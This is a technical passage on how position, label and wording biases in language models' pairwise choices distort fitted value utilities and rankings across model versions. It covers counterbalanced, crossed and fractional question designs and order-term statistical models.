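In this example the fitted utilities equal the true ones multiplied by $1 - 2b$, so as the bias $b$ grows they shrink steadily to zero at $b = 0.5$ and then grow again with the opposite sign. The ranking therefore stays the same until $b = 0.5$ and then reverses, and its Spearman correlation with the older version's ranking jumps from 1 to −1. A team that saw this jump between two releases might conclude that the newer release had changed abruptly, when the bias had only risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

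The usual test of fit, accuracy at predicting the winner of each pair, would not reveal the problem either, because the reversed ranking scores 100 per cent. But its predicted win rates are wrong. It predicts that the first-listed value beats the second-listed value 55 per cent of the time and the last-listed value 69 per cent of the time, while the observed rates are 69 and 55 per cent.

The placement numbers at the top and bottom of a list of $N$ values differ by $2(N-1)/N$, so a bias of 1 can reverse two values only if their true margin is below 1.6 in a list of five, or just under 2 in a very long list. A bias of $b$ pushes neighbours on a long list apart by only $2b/N$. The method would still rank a cure for a disease above a kayak, but most of the values that people want to track in chatbots are much closer together.

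A bias of 1 is realistic. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the same constant for fifteen models that compared answers to factual questions. The estimates ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, which would pick the second of two equally good answers 92 per cent of the time, to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Models from one developer differed widely. Two DeepSeek V4 models were close to zero, at −0.08 and +0.01, unlike the two DeepSeek models above. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had −0.84 and its GPT-5.1 had +0.95, a difference of 1.8. Each estimate uses one to ten sets of thirty answers, and judging facts is a different task from choosing between values, so these numbers show only what sizes of $\Delta b$ are plausible.

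Liu and colleagues found that, in one case, the top of a ranking depended on whether the fit included position. They reanalysed the verdicts of 20 language-model judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations used to compare chatbots. A fit with no position term ranked claude-v1 first among six chatbots. Adding a position term for each judge put GPT-4 first, which matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes on the same answers. The two fits differed only in the order of those top two, for a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Both fits used the same verdicts, so the change in ranking did not come from a change in the judges' preferences.

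A partial imbalance also distorts the result. In a simulation in *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) printed one item of each pair first 75 per cent of the time. Methods that ignored order recovered the true ranking less well than those that included it. A 75 per cent share would halve every $e_i$ for the five values above. A bias of 1 would then bring all five utilities close to zero instead of reversing them.

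### What averaging over both orders leaves behind

Showing every pair equally often in both orders removes the first-order shift, but the bias still affects the fit, because researchers usually average choice rates and not log-odds. The averaged rate for an option with margin $d$ is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}\right) .$$

With a margin of 1 and no bias, the option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. With $b = 2$, it is chosen 95 per cent of the time in the favoured slot and 27 per cent in the other, an average of 61 per cent. The log-odds of 61 per cent are 0.45, so the fitted margin is less than half the true one. The gain in the favoured slot is smaller than the loss in the other because a choice rate can't rise above 100 per cent.

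The table gives the margin that a researcher would infer from the averaged rate of a single pair.

| True margin | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.58 | 2.74 | 1.10 |

Liu and colleagues derive how much position bias shrinks the measured margin between two nearly equal options. If $D$ is the share of ties that go to the first slot minus the share that go to the second, the margin is multiplied by $1 - D^2$. A model that picks the first of two equal options 90 per cent of the time has $D = 0.8$, so its small margins shrink to 36 per cent of their true size. An uneven design makes this worse. In one of their calculations, with $b = 1$ and the better option first in only 40 per cent of comparisons, the fit recovered 0.53 of the true sensitivity to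 quality, compared with about 0.8 when each option came first equally often.

They tested the factor $1 - D^2$ on real judges by estimating each judge's position bias on one set of questions and its sensitivity on another, fitting the sensitivity with and without a position term. For the 15 judges that gave usable ratios, the observed shrinkage matched the factor closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over both orders did not restore the lost sensitivity. After averaging, Llama-4-Scout's fitted sensitivity was 54 per cent of the value from the fit with a position term, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71 per cent. The median was 93 per cent, so the loss was small for most of these judges.

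Because of this compression, a weaker position bias can look like firmer preferences even under perfect counterbalancing. If a new version loses a position bias of 2, a margin that previously measured 0.45 will measure 1.

The bias does not change the ranking if the design includes every pair, uses both orders equally often, and the bias is the same for all pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that the averaged rate always rises with the true margin and equals 50 per cent only at a true tie. The value with the higher true utility therefore has a higher averaged rate against every rival and wins the direct comparison, so it also ranks higher in the fit.

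A balanced design can still reverse the ranking of two values if some pairs are missing. Suppose care lies 2.0 above creativity and privacy lies 2.2 above it. The study compares care with creativity directly but links privacy to creativity only through honesty, which lies halfway between them. Without bias, privacy ranks first, at 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. With $b = 2$, each step of 1.1 shrinks to 0.50, which puts privacy at 1.00, while care's single step of 2.0 shrinks to 1.05, so care ranks first. Small margins shrink proportionally more than large ones, so privacy's two shrunken steps add up to less than a direct comparison would give. Cai and colleagues prove that, except in rare coincidences, no set of Bradley–Terry utilities reproduces the averaged rates exactly once a design contains three values compared with each other.

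A bias that differs between comparisons can also reorder values in a complete, balanced design. Suppose privacy lies 0.1 above care and 2.1 above creativity, and a bias of 2 affects only the comparison of privacy with creativity. Least squares then ranks care (0.63) above privacy (0.41). Real models probably don't have the same bias in every comparison, since Yin and colleagues found that the favoured slot changed with the quality of the options.

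Exchange rates depend on the distances between utilities, so compression can change them even when the ranking stays the same. Take two outcomes that lie 4 and 1 above "no change", a ratio of 4. If the study compares each of them only with "no change", a bias of 2 shrinks these distances to 2.74 and 0.45, a ratio of about 6. If it also compares them with each other, least squares gives a ratio of 4.3. Shrinking all margins by the same factor would change neither these ratios nor the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve of the form $a_X \ln n + b_X$ to the utilities of $n$ units of each good, then find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Multiplying both curves by the same factor doesn't change those quantities. But position bias shrinks small margins more than large ones, so it bends the curves and can change the exchange rates.

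### The same shift from wording

Counterbalancing leaves the wording effect $f_i$ inside each fitted utility, so a change in that effect can also change the ranking. Suppose the wordings differ in one feature, such as whether they describe a value as a prohibition. Let $x_i$ be 1 for values worded that way and 0 for the others, and let $k$ be the model's sensitivity to the feature, so that $f_i = k x_i$. Since the utilities must sum to zero, the change between two versions is

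$$\Delta u_i = \Delta s_i + \Delta k\,(x_i - \bar x) ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the share of values worded as prohibitions. A change in sensitivity shifts all of those values together and pushes every other value the opposite way.

Xu and colleagues proved the single-model version of this identity, in which the fitted value equals the true value plus the sensitivity times the feature. They also tested it on answers whose quality they defined as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added authoritative-sounding phrases with no content to some of the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B compared thirty such answers, a ranking without a wording term placed only half of the five best answers in its top five, and more comparisons did not help.

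The following invented example has four values, with $k$ falling from 0 to −0.5 between versions. Every pair appears in both orders, and neither version has a position bias.

| Value | Worded as a prohibition | True utility, both versions | Fitted, older version | Fitted, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Honesty | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Care | no | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
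| Creativity | no | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

Care rises from third place to first and honesty falls from second to last. A pull that changes a tied pair's choice rate by 12 points lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.

When several values with a shared wording move together, the model's sensitivity to that wording may have changed. Or the model may now care more or less about what those values have in common, since values with similar wording often have similar content. For example, values about avoiding harm are easy to phrase as prohibitions, and a developer may well train a new version to care more about avoiding harm. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the choices because, as Xu and colleagues point out, adding any number to the utilities of all the values with the feature and subtracting the same number from $k$ leaves every choice probability unchanged.

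The same algebra applies to any bias tied to one option, such as a judge's affinity for a particular model in the formula of *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. Such a bias also has a large effect on exchange rates of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues report. If two goods have the same slope $a$, a spurious shift of $\delta$ in the utility of one multiplies or divides the exchange rate by $e^{\delta/a}$. With a slope of 0.5, a shift of 0.4 changes the rate by a factor of 2.2. At that slope, even the rate they report for GPT-4o, ten American lives for one Japanese life, corresponds to a utility gap of only 1.15. Goods described with the same template would mostly share a wording effect, which then cancels. The effect is less likely to cancel in a comparison of an AI's well-being with a person's if the two descriptions differ in style.

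### When a changed bias hides a real shift

The spurious term can also have the opposite sign to a true change and cancel it. Suppose the same five-value list is always shown in the same order, and the older version of the model has no bias and true utilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. In the newer version, the true utilities have reversed and the bias has risen to 1. The newer version's fitted utilities are then the same as the older version's, so the correlation is 1 and the team reports a stable model. The rate of choosing the earlier-listed value did change, from 55 to 69 per cent for neighbours on the list and from 69 to 55 per cent for the first against the last, but a comparison of rankings doesn't show this.

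Balanced designs can hide a change in the strength of a preference. Suppose training doubles the margin between two values from 1 to 2 on the log-odds scale, while the bias $b$ rises from 0 to 2. The averaged choice rate rises only from 73 to 74 per cent, and the fitted margin only from 1.00 to 1.05.

With a very strong bias, nearly every averaged rate is close to 50 per cent. At $b = 4$, an option with a margin of 1 wins 99 per cent of the time in the favoured slot and 5 per cent in the other, an average of 52 per cent. If a study asks ten times in each order, the expected count for that option is 10.4 of the 20 answers, and the answers split exactly ten to ten in about six cases out of ten. It takes about 240 answers for the margin of error to shrink to the rate's distance from 50 per cent, compared with about 14 without bias. The true rates still have the same order, but with 20 answers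 a pair, sampling noise determines much of the fitted ranking. Two versions with identical values and the same strong bias can then produce rankings that hardly agree.

At temperature zero, every pair whose margin is smaller than the bias averages exactly 50 per cent, and repeating the questions will not recover the ranking.

Some models are this biased, at least when judging answers. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99 per cent of judgments when shown each pair of answers in both orders. In a value survey that averages rates across both orders, such a model would look indifferent to nearly everything, whether or not it is.

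Averaging also hides whether the choice changed with the order, which would reveal the problem. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, therefore keeps the two verdicts separate. It counts a comparison as stable only if the judge picks the same winner in both orders, and it publishes the list of unstable comparisons next to the ranking. In value tracking, a growing list of unstable comparisons would be a sign that a version's fitted utilities deserve less trust, even if the ranking looks unchanged.

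### Why adaptive sampling adds to the risk

Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair in both orders, so the first-order shift still cancels under the sampling rule in *Utility Engineering*. But the rule leaves out some pairs, and many of those it includes are near-ties. As a result, the ranking is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, and each margin shrinks by close to the maximum amount.

The loss adds up along the scale. Suppose two outcomes lie 4 apart, with 19 others spaced evenly between them, and the model has $b = 2$. If the study compares only neighbours, each step of 0.2 shrinks to 0.084, and the twenty steps add up to 1.7. A direct comparison of the two ends gives 2.7. With the same bias, the model's range of values therefore appears narrower or wider depending on which pairs the rule chose. Since the rule chooses pairs from each version's own fitted utilities, two versions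 can appear to have different ranges even if their biases are equal.

An optional last step can make such errors permanent. For pairs the study never asked about, a researcher may add "pseudolabels", which are answers the fitted model predicts with enough confidence, and then fit the utilities again. If a bias has distorted the first fit, the second fit uses the distorted predictions as data. The version with the stronger bias also gets fewer pseudolabels, because its compressed margins make the predictions less confident and fewer pairs pass the threshold.

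Other adaptive rules choose the order of the answers as well as the pair. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the rule selected from a list of ordered questions, which determined which answer came first. This would be the most dangerous arrangement for value tracking, because $e_i$ would depend on the answers the version had already given. Each version would then have its own set of placements, so even a constant bias would no longer cancel between versions.

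## Question designs: counterbalancing, crossing and framing randomization

Telling a model to ignore order and labels doesn't work. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two items was closer to a third. GPT-4 picked the first option 64 per cent of the time when the prompt added that the researcher had randomized the order and labels, and 65 per cent of the time when it said the researcher had chosen them. With Llama 3.1, either sentence reversed the bias towards the first option and made it stronger. Researchers therefore have to cancel these biases through the questions they ask.

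### Random order and both orders

The cheapest design flips a coin for each pair to decide which option comes first. On average, position bias then favours no value. But a study gets only one set of flips, and chance will put some values first more often than others. Suppose a team compares $N$ values, flips once for each pair, and keeps that order for every answer to the pair. If the first slot adds $b$ to the log-odds, the identity for spurious shifts implies that the difference between two fitted utilities is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of

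$$b\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} .$$

With 20 values and $b = 1$, this is 0.32. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce it, because they all repeat the same order. Randomizing the order separately for each of ten answers per pair reduces it to about 0.10.

Counterbalancing, which shows every pair in both orders equally often, eliminates this error. A team that already collects ten answers per pair needs no extra calls, since it can collect five in each order instead of ten in random order. Counterbalancing does not remove the compression of margins that comes from averaging choice rates, or any effect of wording.

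Swapping the order is also a better use of calls than repeating a question. *GYROval* describes a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who used language models as judges and tested both approaches on the same budget. GPT-4 agreed with human judgments 60.9 per cent of the time with repeated answers alone, and 62.5 per cent with fewer repeats and swapped positions. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6 and 58.7 per cent. These gains are small, but they required no increase in budget.

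A balanced plan can still produce unbalanced data if some answers go missing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang's parser couldn't read 2,400 of the 6,912 yes/no answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave at maximum reasoning. All but one were usable answers wrapped in formatting marks. The parser could read between 44 and 78 per cent of answers, depending on the question's direction and order, and it read a larger share for dilemmas further from a tie. Averaging the readable answers would have brought back the imbalance that the design was meant to remove. Researchers can avoid this by checking their parser on each new model version and by analysing only pairs with an answer in every form.

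Two versions should also receive the same questions in the same orders. If the team in the example flips new coins for the second version, the estimated difference between two utilities moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.45, even if the values and the bias of 1 stay the same. If the team reuses the first set of flips, a constant bias cancels. The wording should also match across versions. *GYROval* points out that CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values, fits separate prompt template weights for each model, so two models can be tested with different mixtures of prompts.

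### Labels and question direction

Rotating the labels independently of the order gives four forms of each question and doubles the minimum number of calls per pair. It does little to improve the fitted utilities, because pooling both orders already balances the labels. However, it shows whether position bias or label bias changed when the answers to the two orders diverge over time. A team that wants only this diagnosis can run the four forms on a sample of pairs.

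Neutral labels are not a substitute for counterbalancing. In their main experiment, Brucks and Toubia showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. They used 32 prompts for each of 180 trios of sets, varying whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer. Symbols weakened the label bias but strengthened the position bias. GPT-4 chose "B" over "C" 74 per cent of the time and "%" over "\*" 54 per cent of the time, but it chose the first option 73 per cent of the time with symbols, compared with 54 per cent with letters.

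Reversing the question means asking which option the model would reject as well as which it would prefer. This can replace swapping the order only if the bias towards the first option is equally strong in both questions, so that it helps an option in one as much as it hurts it in the other. GPT-4 chose the first option 70 per cent of the time when asked which set was closer and 56 per cent when asked which was farther. Averaged over the two questions, the set printed first would count as the closer one 57 per cent of the time, although the researchers had drawn the sets at random.

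Of these steps, only reversing the question cancels verdict attachment in questions with a verdict. Reversal doubles the number of calls again, and Huang found that the outcome for GPT-5.6-Luna depended on how the researcher reversed the question.

When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over all 32 prompts, GPT-4 chose the second set 50.01 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 50.06 per cent of the time. With single prompts, the share had been as high as 100 per cent. They conclude that aggregating answers this way eliminates the bias, but the even split is almost guaranteed. The 32 prompts include the mirror image of every layout, so a model that looked only at the layout would split its answers evenly. Brucks and Toubia note that a coin flip would be unbiased too. Their better evidence is another experiment with single words, in which aggregated answers agreed more closely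 with a standard measure of word similarity.

A balanced design may also show that the model has little preference. According to *GYROval*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that language models' answers to survey questions became nearly random after correction for order and label biases. This would be useful to know when tracking values, since two model versions with no preferences should not get different rankings.

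### Sampling the wordings

Even with order, labels and direction balanced, a value's estimated utility still depends on how that value is worded. Framing randomization draws the wording of each question from a set of equivalent wordings. Researchers treat these wordings as a sample, like the respondents to a survey. The average over the sample estimates what the model would choose, on average, across all the wordings the researchers could reasonably have used.

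Suppose a team uses $m$ wordings and collects $n$ answers to each. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance of the choice rate between wordings and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance of single answers to the same wording. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{mn} .$$

More answers reduce only the second term. The table uses an invented wording variance of 0.04, so choice rates typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points. The answer variance is 0.25, the largest possible for a choice between two options. Every row uses 100 answers.

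| Wordings | Answers to each | Wording part | Answer part | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.05 |

A researcher who treated the 100 answers to one wording as independent would report a standard error of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.21. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, $1 + r(n-1)$, where $r$ is the share of the variance that lies between wordings. Here $r$ is 0.14 and $n$ is 100, so the answers carry as much information as about seven independent ones.

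Real models seem to behave similarly. Huang's ratings varied far more between forms of a question than between repeats, and when he repeated a question at temperature 1, all the answers were identical in 40 per cent of cases. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability measure only from 0.347 to 0.365.

The last row of the table has the smallest error, but a team that collects only one answer per wording can't tell how much the wordings matter. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes robustness studies that draw a single answer per prompt variant, because a difference between two such answers may come from the prompts or from chance. Collecting two answers to at least some of the wordings is enough to separate variation between wordings from chance variation.

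Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of single answers, but Miller, whom *GYROval* cites, warns that it may move that variance into the differences between questions, where repeating a question can't reduce it. In his true/false example, going from temperature 1 to 0 raised the variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

When a team compares versions, it should draw the wordings once and use them for both. If wording effects are equally large in the two versions and have a correlation of $\rho$ (here a correlation between wording effects, not between rankings), the variance of the measured change is

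$$\frac{2\sigma_w^2(1-\rho)}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{mn} .$$

With 4 wordings, 25 answers to each, the variances above and $\rho = 0.9$, this comes to 0.007. Using new wordings for the second version would make $\rho$ zero and raise it to 0.025. Reusing wordings still leaves some error, because $\rho$ is below 1 whenever the versions react differently to the same wordings, and only a larger $m$ reduces this error. A team with four wordings could mistake a real change in sensitivity to those four for a change in values.

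### Whether a reworded value is the same value

Framing randomization assumes that the wordings mean the same thing, which is hard to ensure. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) explains that a model infers things the prompt leaves unstated, so a new wording can change the problem even if every stated fact stays the same. In a market research example from Brucks and Toubia, changing the price in a prompt also changed what the model assumed about the consumer. The same problem arises with a value such as privacy. "Keep the diagnosis confidential" suggests a professional duty, while "hide the diagnosis from the family" suggests deceit, and a model might reasonably treat these as different acts.

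Rules for writing the variants help. Huang rewrote his questions using a fixed guide that allowed no negation and no new facts, and had the results independently checked. Seven of the 20 question pairs came word for word from earlier research. One of them already used "approve" and "oppose", so it was the same in the old and new sets and served as a control.

Another check is to estimate a separate utility for each wording. If the four wordings of privacy lie closer to one another than to the wordings of care, the average for privacy describes something coherent. If one of them lies far from the other three, the statistics can't show whether the model is sensitive to phrasing or whether that wording describes a different value. People have to settle this by reading the wordings, preferably without knowing the model's answers. A team that drops wordings because the model answered them unusually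 will underestimate the wording variance, because it has selected the remaining wordings for agreement.

Even when wordings differ in meaning, researchers can track the average as a fixed mixture of related values, as long as the wordings stay the same for both versions. They shouldn't call that mixture "privacy" without saying what went into it.

### What a full design costs

In a crossed design, every wording appears with every order and every label assignment. Twenty values make 190 pairs. Two orders, two label assignments and four wordings make 16 forms of each question, and five answers to each form make 80 calls per pair, or 15,200 calls per model version. Adding a reversed form of each question would double this to 30,400.

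The easiest way to reduce the number of calls is to cut the repeats. Asking each of the 16 forms once per pair takes 3,040 calls and still covers every combination. The estimate for each pair becomes noisier, but each value's utility is estimated from 19 pairs, and averaging over the forms also removes some of the randomness. A null run on the same version shows how much noise remains.

A fractional design instead uses a balanced subset of the forms. In this example, a half design uses 8 of the 16 forms. Wordings 1 and 2 always print "A" above "B", and wordings 3 and 4 always print "B" above "A". Within each wording, each option takes the first slot once and the letter "A" once. With five answers per form, this takes 7,600 calls.

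| Design | Forms per pair | Calls per version |
|---|---|---|
| Full, five answers per form | 16 | 15,200 |
| Half, five answers per form | 8 | 7,600 |
| Quarter, five answers per form | 4 | 3,800 |
| Full, one answer per form | 16 | 3,040 |

The half design cannot show whether a bias depends on the wording. Under wordings 1 and 2, the first option is labelled "A", so its advantage is the sum of the position and label biases. Under wordings 3 and 4, it is labelled "B", so its advantage is the position bias minus the label bias. Half the sum of the two advantages gives the position bias, and half the difference gives the label bias. Suppose a model has no label bias, but has a position bias of 0.6 under wordings 1 and 2 and of 0.2 under wordings 3 and 4. The calculation gives the correct average position bias of 0.4, but it also gives a label bias of 0.2 when the true value is zero.

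Interactions like this are common. The position bias that Brucks and Toubia measured depended on the type of label, whether the question asked for the "closer" or "farther" option, and whether the model had to explain its answer. A half design is still good enough for estimating utilities, because the biases cancel within each wording, but it isn't reliable for identifying which bias changed.

The quarter design uses each wording in only one form, so within a single pair, the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of order and label. Researchers can vary the assignment from pair to pair and separate the effects across all the pairs if the biases are about the same for every pair. This assumption is risky because Yin and colleagues found that position bias changed direction between good and bad options. The quarter design also costs more here than the full design with one answer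 per form.

Fractional designs become more useful as the number of features grows. With question direction, a second set of labels and eight wordings, there would be 128 forms, and asking every question just once in each form would take 24,320 calls. *TCARD* (2026) used a fractional design to find which of 15 optional instructions help a model solve school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained exactly three instructions, and the design tested 21 of the 455 possible combinations, or about 4.6 per cent. Every run used the same 200 problems, so differences in the score came only from the prompt. A design this small can estimate the effect of each instruction but not every interaction between them.

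Randomly sampling forms is a less structured way to save calls. *GYROval* describes PromptEval, which gives different questions to different prompt templates and uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results. PromptEval estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates with about as many calls as testing two of them in full.

### Ways around the forced code

In all of these designs, the model has to answer with a letter or a word. Researchers can also change what the model is allowed to answer.

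**A tie option** lets a model express indifference directly, but it also creates a new response habit, the readiness to say "tie", which can change too. Suppose an older version picks privacy over care in 60 of 100 answers and never declares a tie. The newer version declares 40 ties, taken equally from both sides, which leaves 40 answers for privacy and 20 for care. If the researcher drops the ties, the rate for privacy rises from 60 to 67 per cent and the preference looks stronger. If each tie counts as half an answer for each side, the rate stays at 60 per cent. But if the ties had come from each side in proportion to its original share, leaving 36 and 24, dropping them would give 60 per cent and counting halves would give 56. Neither rule is always right, so a study should publish all three counts. Zhou and Ackerman let the judges of their models' writing declare ties and dropped them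 from the win rates, which is reasonable for their purpose but would be risky for tracking.

**Graded ratings.** A rating question presents one option at a time, so the answer can't depend on which option comes first. The number of calls grows with the number of values, not the number of pairs. Twenty values under the 24 rating conditions that Huang used, with five answers each, would take 2,400 calls. Ratings have other biases, however. In Huang's data, the direction of the scale (whether a high number means "acceptable" or "unacceptable") accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation between forms, and its combination with the wording accounted for another 25 per cent. Even so, ratings from different forms agreed far better than the forced choices did. A model may also rate nearly everything highly, which gives no ranking.

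Ratings and choices may measure different things. Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time and later choose between them. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice but chose a different response in all eight comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options and safety. Across configurations, the median rank correlation between the value profiles from ratings and from choices was 0.73, so a team that switched formats between versions would see a substantial change in the ranking.

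Huang also had models state their decision in their own words, with no letters, numbers or yes/no. Judges from two model families then classified 23,035 answers, from 21 of the 23 configurations, as the greater-good course, the rule-following course or no clear commitment. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of the answers, and they agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found a clear decision and the other found none. Changing the order in which a judge saw the courses reversed none of 2,257 decisions.

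Across dilemmas, the transcribed decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the models' ratings and the stance that Huang calculated from the balanced forced choices. This is good evidence that the three methods measure something in common, but weaker evidence that any one of them would put two neighbouring values in the right order, since a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

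The weak point is the boundary between a decision and a refusal to decide. Huang read 120 difficult answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. He and the judges nearly always agreed on which course an answer favoured, but on whether it favoured one at all, he agreed with one judge in 88 per cent of cases and with the other in 78 per cent. If a new version hedges more, many of its answers will fall at this boundary. The instruction also matters. Huang told the models "You must decide." According to *GYROval*, CDEval examined six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found five balanced, with no explicit preference. Six answers are too few to prove much, but a free-text format probably gets clear decisions only if it forces a choice.

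Free text needs two calls per answer, so the full design above would take 30,400 calls. But the team keeps the text, so when a judge model changes, they can transcribe the old answers again with the new judge and compare both versions on equal terms. This is impossible with a stored "A" or "B".

Recording a decision is much easier than inferring values from prose. Chetvergov and colleagues used five automatic scoring methods to estimate how strongly free answers expressed each of ten values. One method found no values in nearly half of the answers, while the others found some in at least 96 per cent. Huang's agreement rates therefore apply to choices between two stated courses of action and are weak evidence about open-ended value profiles.

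### What published studies balanced and reported

Most published studies that fit utilities to forced choices balance the order. Few of them balance anything else in their main procedure.

| Study | Order | Wording and context | Figures on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Both, pooled | One main prompt, others in separate checks | Accuracy on held-back pairs, correlations between prompts |
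| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | Both, five answers each, pooled | One prompt | Accuracy of the fit, share of preference cycles |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Both, one answer each | Four sets of situations, one choice format | Size of the order effect in each configuration |
| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Both, 20 answers each for countries and ten each for outcomes | Five contexts, paraphrases for one model | Changes in rank between contexts |
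| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | Both, crossed with labels and direction | Several wordings of each question | Every bias, with an interval |

Zhou and Ackerman's main text describes counterbalancing for the judges but not for the choices used to estimate utilities. It also reports the fit's accuracy and checks for cycles, but neither can show whether a bias changed, because a fit distorted by position bias can still predict every winner.

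Studies also differ in how they treat pairs where the order changed the answer. *How AI Systems Think About Education* averaged the two orders, on the grounds that order effects mostly signal indifference. Chetvergov and colleagues, in a test of whether models prefer their own earlier answers, gave such pairs a score of zero and kept them in the average. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* dropped them from one of its tests of country preferences, which left about 80 per cent of the trials. The researchers meant this to be conservative, and it is sensible for comparing contexts within one model. It could mislead in comparisons between versions, because a version with a stronger position bias loses more of its close pairs, and the two versions would then be compared on different questions.

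*GYROval* reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring values or cultural orientation in language models and found that only three reported reliability figures. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that the way earlier studies presented the options had confounded their results. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' answers.

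Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, suggest using specification curve analysis, a social science method in which researchers run every prompt they could justify and show how the result varies. They applied it to models that simulate survey respondents, with 2,592 combinations of design choices across six models. For value tracking, the equivalent would be to show the change between versions separately for each order, label assignment and wording. A shift from privacy to care that appears in all 16 forms is much more convincing than one that appears only when care comes first.

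Publishing the raw answers lets other researchers refit the data with a term for position or wording, even if the original analysis had none. Huang released every trial with its prompt, answer and date, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* released more than 1.2 million choices along with the models' reasoning.

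## Statistical models and checks that separate bias change from value change

A balanced design stops position bias from favouring any value, but averaging the answers from the two orders hides how strong the bias was. A statistical model can instead estimate the bias and the utilities together, separately for each version of the language model, so a researcher can see which of them changed.

### A term for the order

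In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model with a term for the order of the two options. Cai and colleagues use this extension for language models and give each model its own order term. For tracking, each version $v$ gets its own utilities and its own term:

$$\ln\frac{P_v(i \text{ over } j)}{P_v(j \text{ over } i)} = s_{i,v} - s_{j,v} + b_v\,o_{ij} ,$$

where $o_{ij}$ is +1 when the question prints $i$ first and −1 when it prints $j$ first. A positive $b_v$ is a pull towards the first option.

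When a study shows a pair in both orders, the margin is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the position bias $b$ is half their difference. Suppose privacy beats care 88 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so the margin and $b$ are both about 1. Averaging the two choice rates would give 69 per cent, which compresses the margin to 0.80. The fit avoids this because it averages log-odds instead of rates.

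If every pair appears equally often in both orders, a maximum-likelihood fit ranks the values by their total number of wins, with or without the order term $b$. Adding the term changes the distances between values, and any exchange rates based on them, but not the ranking. Its main use in a balanced study is to estimate $b$ so that researchers can compare it between model versions. In an unbalanced study, adding the term can also change the ranking.

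In the simulations where Cai and colleagues printed one item of each pair first 75 per cent of the time, the fitted estimates of $b$ were off by about 0.04 with ten items, four judges and 20,000 comparisons. Methods that ignored order, in effect setting $b$ to zero, were off by 0.68. In a harder version, each judge had quirks about particular pairs that the formula left out. As the number of comparisons rose from 400 to 12,800, the error in $b$ fell from 0.37 to 0.11.

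The formula assumes that $b$ is the same for every pair, so Cai and colleagues also let it vary at random from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The error in the average $b$ rose to 0.11. Their ranking, which also used 800 simulated human comparisons, got worse but stayed better than one that ignored order. These results are reassuring about random variation, but less so about the variation Yin and colleagues found, where position bias depends on the quality of the options and so follows the utilities. A study whose list mixes good and bad outcomes should estimate a separate $b$ for each kind of pair.

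Cai and colleagues tested the method on real data, using more than 410,000 judgments in which 21 language models compared chatbot answers in both orders. The fitted order effects differed in size and sign from model to model. For five order-sensitive models, the researchers then discarded 95 per cent of the judgments from one of the two orders. Fits without an order term then predicted human preferences much worse, while the predictions of fits with an order term hardly changed. These models were judging the quality of answers, so the data support the method but do not show how large $b$ is in choices between values.

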